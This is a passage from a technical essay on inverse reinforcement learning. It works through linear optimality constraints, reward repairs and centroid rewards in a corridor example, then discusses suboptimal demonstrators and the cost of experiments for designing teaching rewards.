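The corridor shows why the conditions are linear. Let R₁ to R₄ be the rewards for stepping right from cells 1 to 4, and L₁ to L₄ the rewards for stepping left. The expert always steps right, so the expert's value in each cell is a discounted sum of rewards for right moves:

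V₄ = R₄

V₃ = R₃ + 0.9R₄

V₂ = R₂ + 0.9R₃ + 0.81R₄

V₁ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 0.81R₃ + 0.729R₄

A policy is optimal if no single departure from it would be an improvement. Stepping left from cell 4 earns L₄ and leads to cell 3, so leaving the corridor is the better choice if R₄ ≥ L₄ + 0.9V₃. Substituting for V₃ and collecting terms gives the condition for cell 4, and the other three follow in the same way:

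| Cell | Condition for stepping right to be optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1R₁ + 0.09R₂ + 0.081R₃ + 0.0729R₄ ≥ L₁ |
| 2 | 0.19R₂ + 0.171R₃ + 0.1539R₄ ≥ L₂ + 0.9R₁ |
| 3 | 0.19R₃ + 0.171R₄ ≥ L₃ + 0.9R₂ |
| 4 | 0.19R₄ ≥ L₄ + 0.9R₃ |

These inequalities are linear because they only multiply the unknown rewards by fixed numbers and add them up. The matrix inequality in The Gradient's explainer expresses the same conditions for any number of states, provided the reward depends only on the state.

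Linearity also makes the feasible set convex. If two rewards satisfy all four conditions, so does any weighted average of them.

*Reward Compatibility* mentions another way to describe the set, which builds each reward from a value function and an advantage function:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ · expected V(s′) + A(s, a)

V can be any function of the state. A must be 0 for the expert's move and at most 0 for every other move. In the corridor, a designer can choose four values and four penalties for stepping left, and each choice gives a different feasible reward. If the expert follows the entropy formula, as Shehab and colleagues assume, the frequency of each mistake determines its penalty, and the designer can choose only the values.

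### The hand-made repairs as constraints

Each of Rucker and colleagues' repairs has a counterpart that a solver can impose while it chooses the reward.

| Repair after the inference | Constraint during the inference |
|---|---|
| Subtract the reward for touching nothing from all rewards | One chosen move earns exactly 0 |
| Raise negative rewards to 0 and lower the highest ones to a cap | Every reward lies between 0 and a maximum |
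| Smooth the displayed points over time | The rewards for consecutive moves differ by at most δ |

All of these constraints are linear. For example, limiting the difference between two rewards x and y to δ takes two inequalities, x − y ≤ δ and y − x ≤ δ. With the limit on change, unlike with the original smoothing, the reward depends only on the current state and move.

People may also judge each move by the points it earns, so it makes sense to require the expert's move to earn at least m more points than any other move in the same state. The solver then needs an objective, which could be to maximise m or to minimise a sparsity penalty such as the sum of absolute rewards. Either choice keeps the problem convex.

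Zhu and colleagues already put upper and lower bounds on the reward in their version of Ng and Russell's method. Their published program is about 30 lines long, and each of the other constraints would add only a line or two.

### Repairing eight rewards separately or together

None of these papers uses the corridor, so we calculated the figures here ourselves. We start with the advantage reward, which gives 0 for each step to the right and a small penalty for each step to the left, and try to remove the negative numbers.

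| Method | Right moves, cells 1 to 4 | Left moves, cells 1 to 4 | Best plan in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | All plans tie |
| Add 0.2 to every move | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.127, 0.046, 0.029, 0.01 | Step back and forth for 1.0 (leaving earns 0.2) |
| Choose all eight together | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 2.0 | 0.13, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | Leave for 2.0 |
| Choose together, then cap at 0.22 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.13, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | Stay inside for 1.0 (leaving earns 0.22) |

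The first two methods fail for familiar reasons, but the joint solution works. Its reward is the goal reward shaped by potentials of −1.3, −1.2, −1.1 and −1 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for cell 5. For example, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns 0.9 × (−1.2) + 1.3 = 0.22, and the exit earns 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

No move loses points under this reward, and stepping right always earns more immediately than stepping left. The shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy is unchanged. Stepping right also seems better to a learner who looks two, three or four moves ahead and expects to step right after the first. Many other potentials have these properties, including the ones that avoided losses in the earlier discussion of how people read points.

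The last row shows what happens if a designer then finds 2.0 too large and lowers it to 0.22, the next highest reward. In cell 4, leaving now earns 0.22, while every plan that stays inside forever earns 1.0. Leaving is the best choice only if the exit reward is more than 1.0. At exactly 1.0, the cap has removed all of the original goal reward and left only the shaping, under which all policies are equally good.

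The inequality for cell 4 shows the mistake. It requires 0.19R₄ to be at least L₄ + 0.9R₃, which is 0.19 here. Capping reduces the left-hand side from 0.38 to 0.042, so the inequality no longer holds. Clipping and capping adjust one reward at a time, but these inequalities link the rewards of different cells.

### Which constraints conflict

Since no reward is negative, the condition for cell 4 requires R₄ to be at least 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74, times R₃. If R₄ were smaller, a learner in cell 4 would do better to keep going back to cell 3 and collecting R₃ again. The final reward must therefore be large if the points are never negative and each correct step earns something.

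This conflicts with the limit on change. If the step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 1 point, the next step has to earn at least 3.74 points more. Allowing losses removes the problem, because a reward of −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping right doesn't change along the expert's path. The designer has to choose between avoiding losses for the learner and keeping the points even.

The large exit reward would also be a problem on a display like the one in the target game, where a full circle means 2 points. With the joint solution, the exit would fill the circle, the other right moves 10 or 11 per cent of it, and the left moves between 0.5 and 6.5 per cent. Few people could compare such small amounts at a glance, which is the problem Rucker and colleagues' cap was meant to solve.

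Fixing the zero point causes a different conflict. A natural reward for bumping into the left-hand wall is 0, since the learner doesn't move. In a shaped version of the goal reward, the reward for the bump is −0.1 times the potential of cell 1, so that potential would have to be 0. Because no reward may be negative, the other three potentials would then have to be 0 as well, leaving the plain goal reward, which gives no guidance in cells 1 to 3. Rewarding each right move by at least m more than the left move requires a reward of at least m/0.9 for the bump.

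The feasible set also contains rewards that aren't shaped versions of the goal reward, and one of them avoids this conflict. It gives 1 point for each step right inside the corridor, 5 for the exit and 0 for every step left, including the bump. All four inequalities hold, though only just in cell 4, where leaving at once earns 5 and going back one cell first earns 4.95. This reward has only three different values, so it is much easier to remember than the joint solution.

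However, it describes someone who enjoys stepping right as well as reaching the exit. Suppose a builder opens the left-hand wall, so that cell 1 leads directly into cell 5, and the exit earns 5 points by either route. A learner in cell 1 who plans ahead will still take the long route, because it earns 6.36. With the joint solution, a program can recalculate the points from the goal reward and the same potentials. The shortcut then earns 2.3 and the long route 2.03, so the learner takes the shortcut.

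A learner who looks only at the next move would also take the shortcut from cell 1. In cell 2, the new exit is nearer, but stepping right still earns more immediate points (0.21 against 0.03), so this learner goes the longer way.

The designer may use the simpler reward if we assume the expert is optimal, because the expert's behaviour is consistent with it. If we instead assume the expert pursues the goal reward and makes mistakes according to the entropy formula, only shaped versions of the goal reward fit the behaviour, and the conflict over the zero point is unavoidable.

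### The average of all feasible rewards

An algorithm can average all the feasible rewards instead of adding constraints until one remains. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli do this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* to predict how an expert would behave in a new environment from the expert's earlier behaviour alone. They choose the policy that does best on average over the feasible rewards, rather than assuming that an arbitrary one is true or preparing for the worst one.

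A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so its average total over a set of reward functions equals its total under their average. The problem therefore reduces to finding that average, the centroid of the set, and planning with it.

An average needs boundaries, because the feasible set extends without limit. The obvious choice is to keep all rewards between −1 and 1, but this favours some policies, because more of the allowed rewards make them optimal. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the values and advantages, which makes the volume the same for every policy the expert might have. The centroid then has a simple formula, up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant:

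| Assumed expert | Average feasible reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes an optimal move | 1 for the expert's move, 0 for any other |
| Follows the entropy formula | log π(a given s) |
| Prefers moves with higher optimal action values, but sometimes errs | log π(a given s) − log of the most probable move's probability |

The second row is the log-policy reward. The entropy bonus alone did not favour it over the goal reward, but averaging does, because positive and negative values of V cancel out.

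These formulas need no model of the environment, so an algorithm can estimate the rewards from recorded demonstrations. If the expert is optimal, the algorithm assigns a reward of 1 to each move that appears in the recordings and 0 to the alternatives in the same state. In a state the expert never visited, all moves get the same reward.

The first formula suits teaching in that it uses only two values, has no losses and shows clearly whether each move is good, but it fails in the corridor. There it gives 1 point for every step right, so a learner who plans ahead shuttles back and forth forever. Lazzati and Metelli study tasks that never end, where adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. We can fix the problem in the corridor by subtracting 1 from every reward, which brings back losses, or by continuing to give a point per step after the learner has left.

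The average reward also fails to capture the expert's goal. Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on 10 × 10 grids in which the new environment reversed the directions of movement, so that the action for moving left now moved right. Planning with the average reward mostly repeated the expert's actions, even though they now led elsewhere. This is because the feasible rewards correspond to different goals, and all they have in common is that the expert's moves are good under each of them. For teaching, such a reward is little more useful than the expert's policy.

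### Experts who make mistakes

The inequalities allow no errors. Someone who bumps into the wall once on the way from cell 1 to the exit earns 0.656 instead of 0.729, so under the strict definition, the goal reward can't explain the walk.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the strict method may return a reward of zero everywhere if the expert's actions aren't consistent with a single aim, as when an animal in an experiment pursues one subgoal after another. They divide the recording into stretches and infer a separate reward for each. The expert's moves in each stretch only have to be the best among the states visited in that stretch.

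Another approach is to allow violations but penalise them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a version of IRL in which each inequality has its own slack variable, the amount by which the expert may fall short of it. A constant C determines how heavily these shortfalls count against a reward. The problem remains convex, but the designer must also choose C.

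Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, put a limit on each demonstrator's total error instead. For every demonstrator, someone states a number ε, and a reward is feasible if

best possible total − demonstrator's total ≤ ε

This condition can also be written with linear inequalities. For the walker who bumped once, the goal reward is feasible if ε is at least 0.073. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. These constraints keep each reward between 0 and 1 and exclude the zero reward, but they still allow a reward that is the same everywhere.

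With several demonstrators, a reward has to satisfy all their conditions, so each new person can only shrink the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that this can identify the right rewards even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that acted as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew about a single portal and ignored the others. If a reward undervalues a portal, the person who used that portal looks worse than their stated ε allows, so the method rejects the reward.

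| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| 1, who knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The numbers measure how far the truly optimal policy scores below the best policy when both are judged by the inferred reward, so 0 is perfect. The maximum entropy method hardly improved because it fitted one reward to all the recordings, and in most of them people walked past most of the portals.

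This could be useful for teaching, because colleagues often know different parts of a job and none does all of it well. A teacher could combine their knowledge in one reward. But somebody has to provide the values of ε. Values that are too small can exclude the true reward, and values that are too large exclude very little. When the values are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large ones and reducing them while monitoring the results.

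Many reward functions usually remain, and Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators' average total reward exceeds that of a clearly worse baseline policy by the most. In teaching, recordings of beginners could serve as this baseline. The inferred reward function would then emphasise the differences between beginners and demonstrators, though it might also reward harmless differences in style.

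*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* uses "constraint" differently, to mean a list of states that nobody may enter. It argues that a simple reward with a few forbidden states can explain behaviour more clearly than a complicated reward. In its 6 × 6 grid, some experts preferred grass and others preferred rocks, and all had to avoid water. From 20 unlabelled demonstrations, the algorithm separated the two groups and correctly marked the water as forbidden.

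A rule such as "never enter the water" is easy to teach, but the algorithm also forbade some ordinary cells just because no expert had gone there. A novice would have no way to tell these cells from real dangers.

### Unknown transitions and large tasks

We could write down the corridor's inequalities because we know where each move leads. For many of the skills that people want to learn, someone would first have to estimate this. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much data any method needs to estimate the whole feasible set, even with a simulator that can try any move in any state. The number of trials grows at least in proportion to

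H³ · S · A · (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the permitted error, and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. Doubling the number of steps makes the requirement eight times as large, while doubling the number of states makes it about four times as large if the task has many states.

A designer who has only recordings can't try new moves. *Reward Compatibility* describes work on this situation that replaces the exact feasible set with two others, the largest set of rewards that are certain to be feasible and the smallest set that is certain to contain all the feasible ones. A cautious teacher would choose from the first set, because every reward in it makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

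The size of the target game is a separate difficulty. The optimality conditions apply to each of its roughly 10⁸⁹ states, and no solver can handle that many inequalities. Limits on the rewards would still be easy to impose, because they cover only 3,456 kinds of touch.

For large tasks, Kim and colleagues represent the reward and the value function with neural networks and replace the inequalities with penalties for breaking them. They tested this by training a small language model on examples from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The resulting scores ranked the correct answer above a near miss 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method.

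But the penalties apply only to recorded situations, and they discourage violations without preventing them. The points could therefore be wrong in situations that beginners get into and experts avoid. Recordings of beginners would also help here by showing which mistakes the algorithm should check.

### Choosing the settings

When the constraints conflict, a designer still has to decide how much each one matters. Zhu and colleagues' rule sets the sparsity penalty automatically, and in the corridor it left a single negative reward for entering cell 1. But the rule depends only on the task and the expert, so it doesn't account for the person who will use the reward.

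The constraints used here make assumptions about how well that person plans. The optimality inequalities suit a learner who plans perfectly, and the margin m suits one who looks only at the next move. A designer can cover learners in between by requiring a margin at several horizons, as ExpRD's informativeness measure does, which also keeps the problem linear. But the designer still won't know how large a difference in points people notice, how much they dislike losses, or how they react when points suddenly change. The experiments on feedback give only rough answers, and they used other tasks.

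It might be better to measure which settings help people learn. A designer could choose a maximum reward, a margin and a sparsity penalty, infer a reward with these settings, and use it to teach a group of people. The designer would then compare the group's progress with that of groups taught with other settings, adjust the settings and repeat. The inference would remain a convex problem, but the search for good settings would not, because there is no formula for how people's progress depends on them. The designer should measure progress by how well people perform after the points are removed. Otherwise, the search would favour settings that turn the reward into a list of instructions.

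Rucker and colleagues recruited 6,155 people for their experiments, kept the data of 3,099 and paid about $840 in total, before any fees. Players' scores had a standard deviation of about 14 touches, so a researcher would need about 3,200 usable players in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one touch between two settings. If half the recruits had to be excluded, as in these experiments, the researcher would have to recruit about 12,700 people, which would cost $1,270 at 10 cents each.

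This is affordable for a game that lasts 15 seconds. For a skill that takes an hour of practice, the same comparison would need more than 6,000 hours of people's time, and the settings that suit one task may not suit another. Several things could reduce the cost:

- Larger effects. A difference of two touches would need only a quarter as many people.
- Using each player's earlier score to predict the later one. If this explained half the variation between players, half as many people would be enough.
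- Varying several settings at once in a balanced design, so that each person's result provides information about all of them.
- Trying the settings on simulated learners first, as the designers of the drone coach did with simulated pilots. This can remove clearly bad settings, but only to the extent that the simulated learners make the same mistakes as people.

A search over many settings also tends to pick one that did well partly by luck, so the designer would have to test the chosen reward on new learners and compare them with a group that practises without it.
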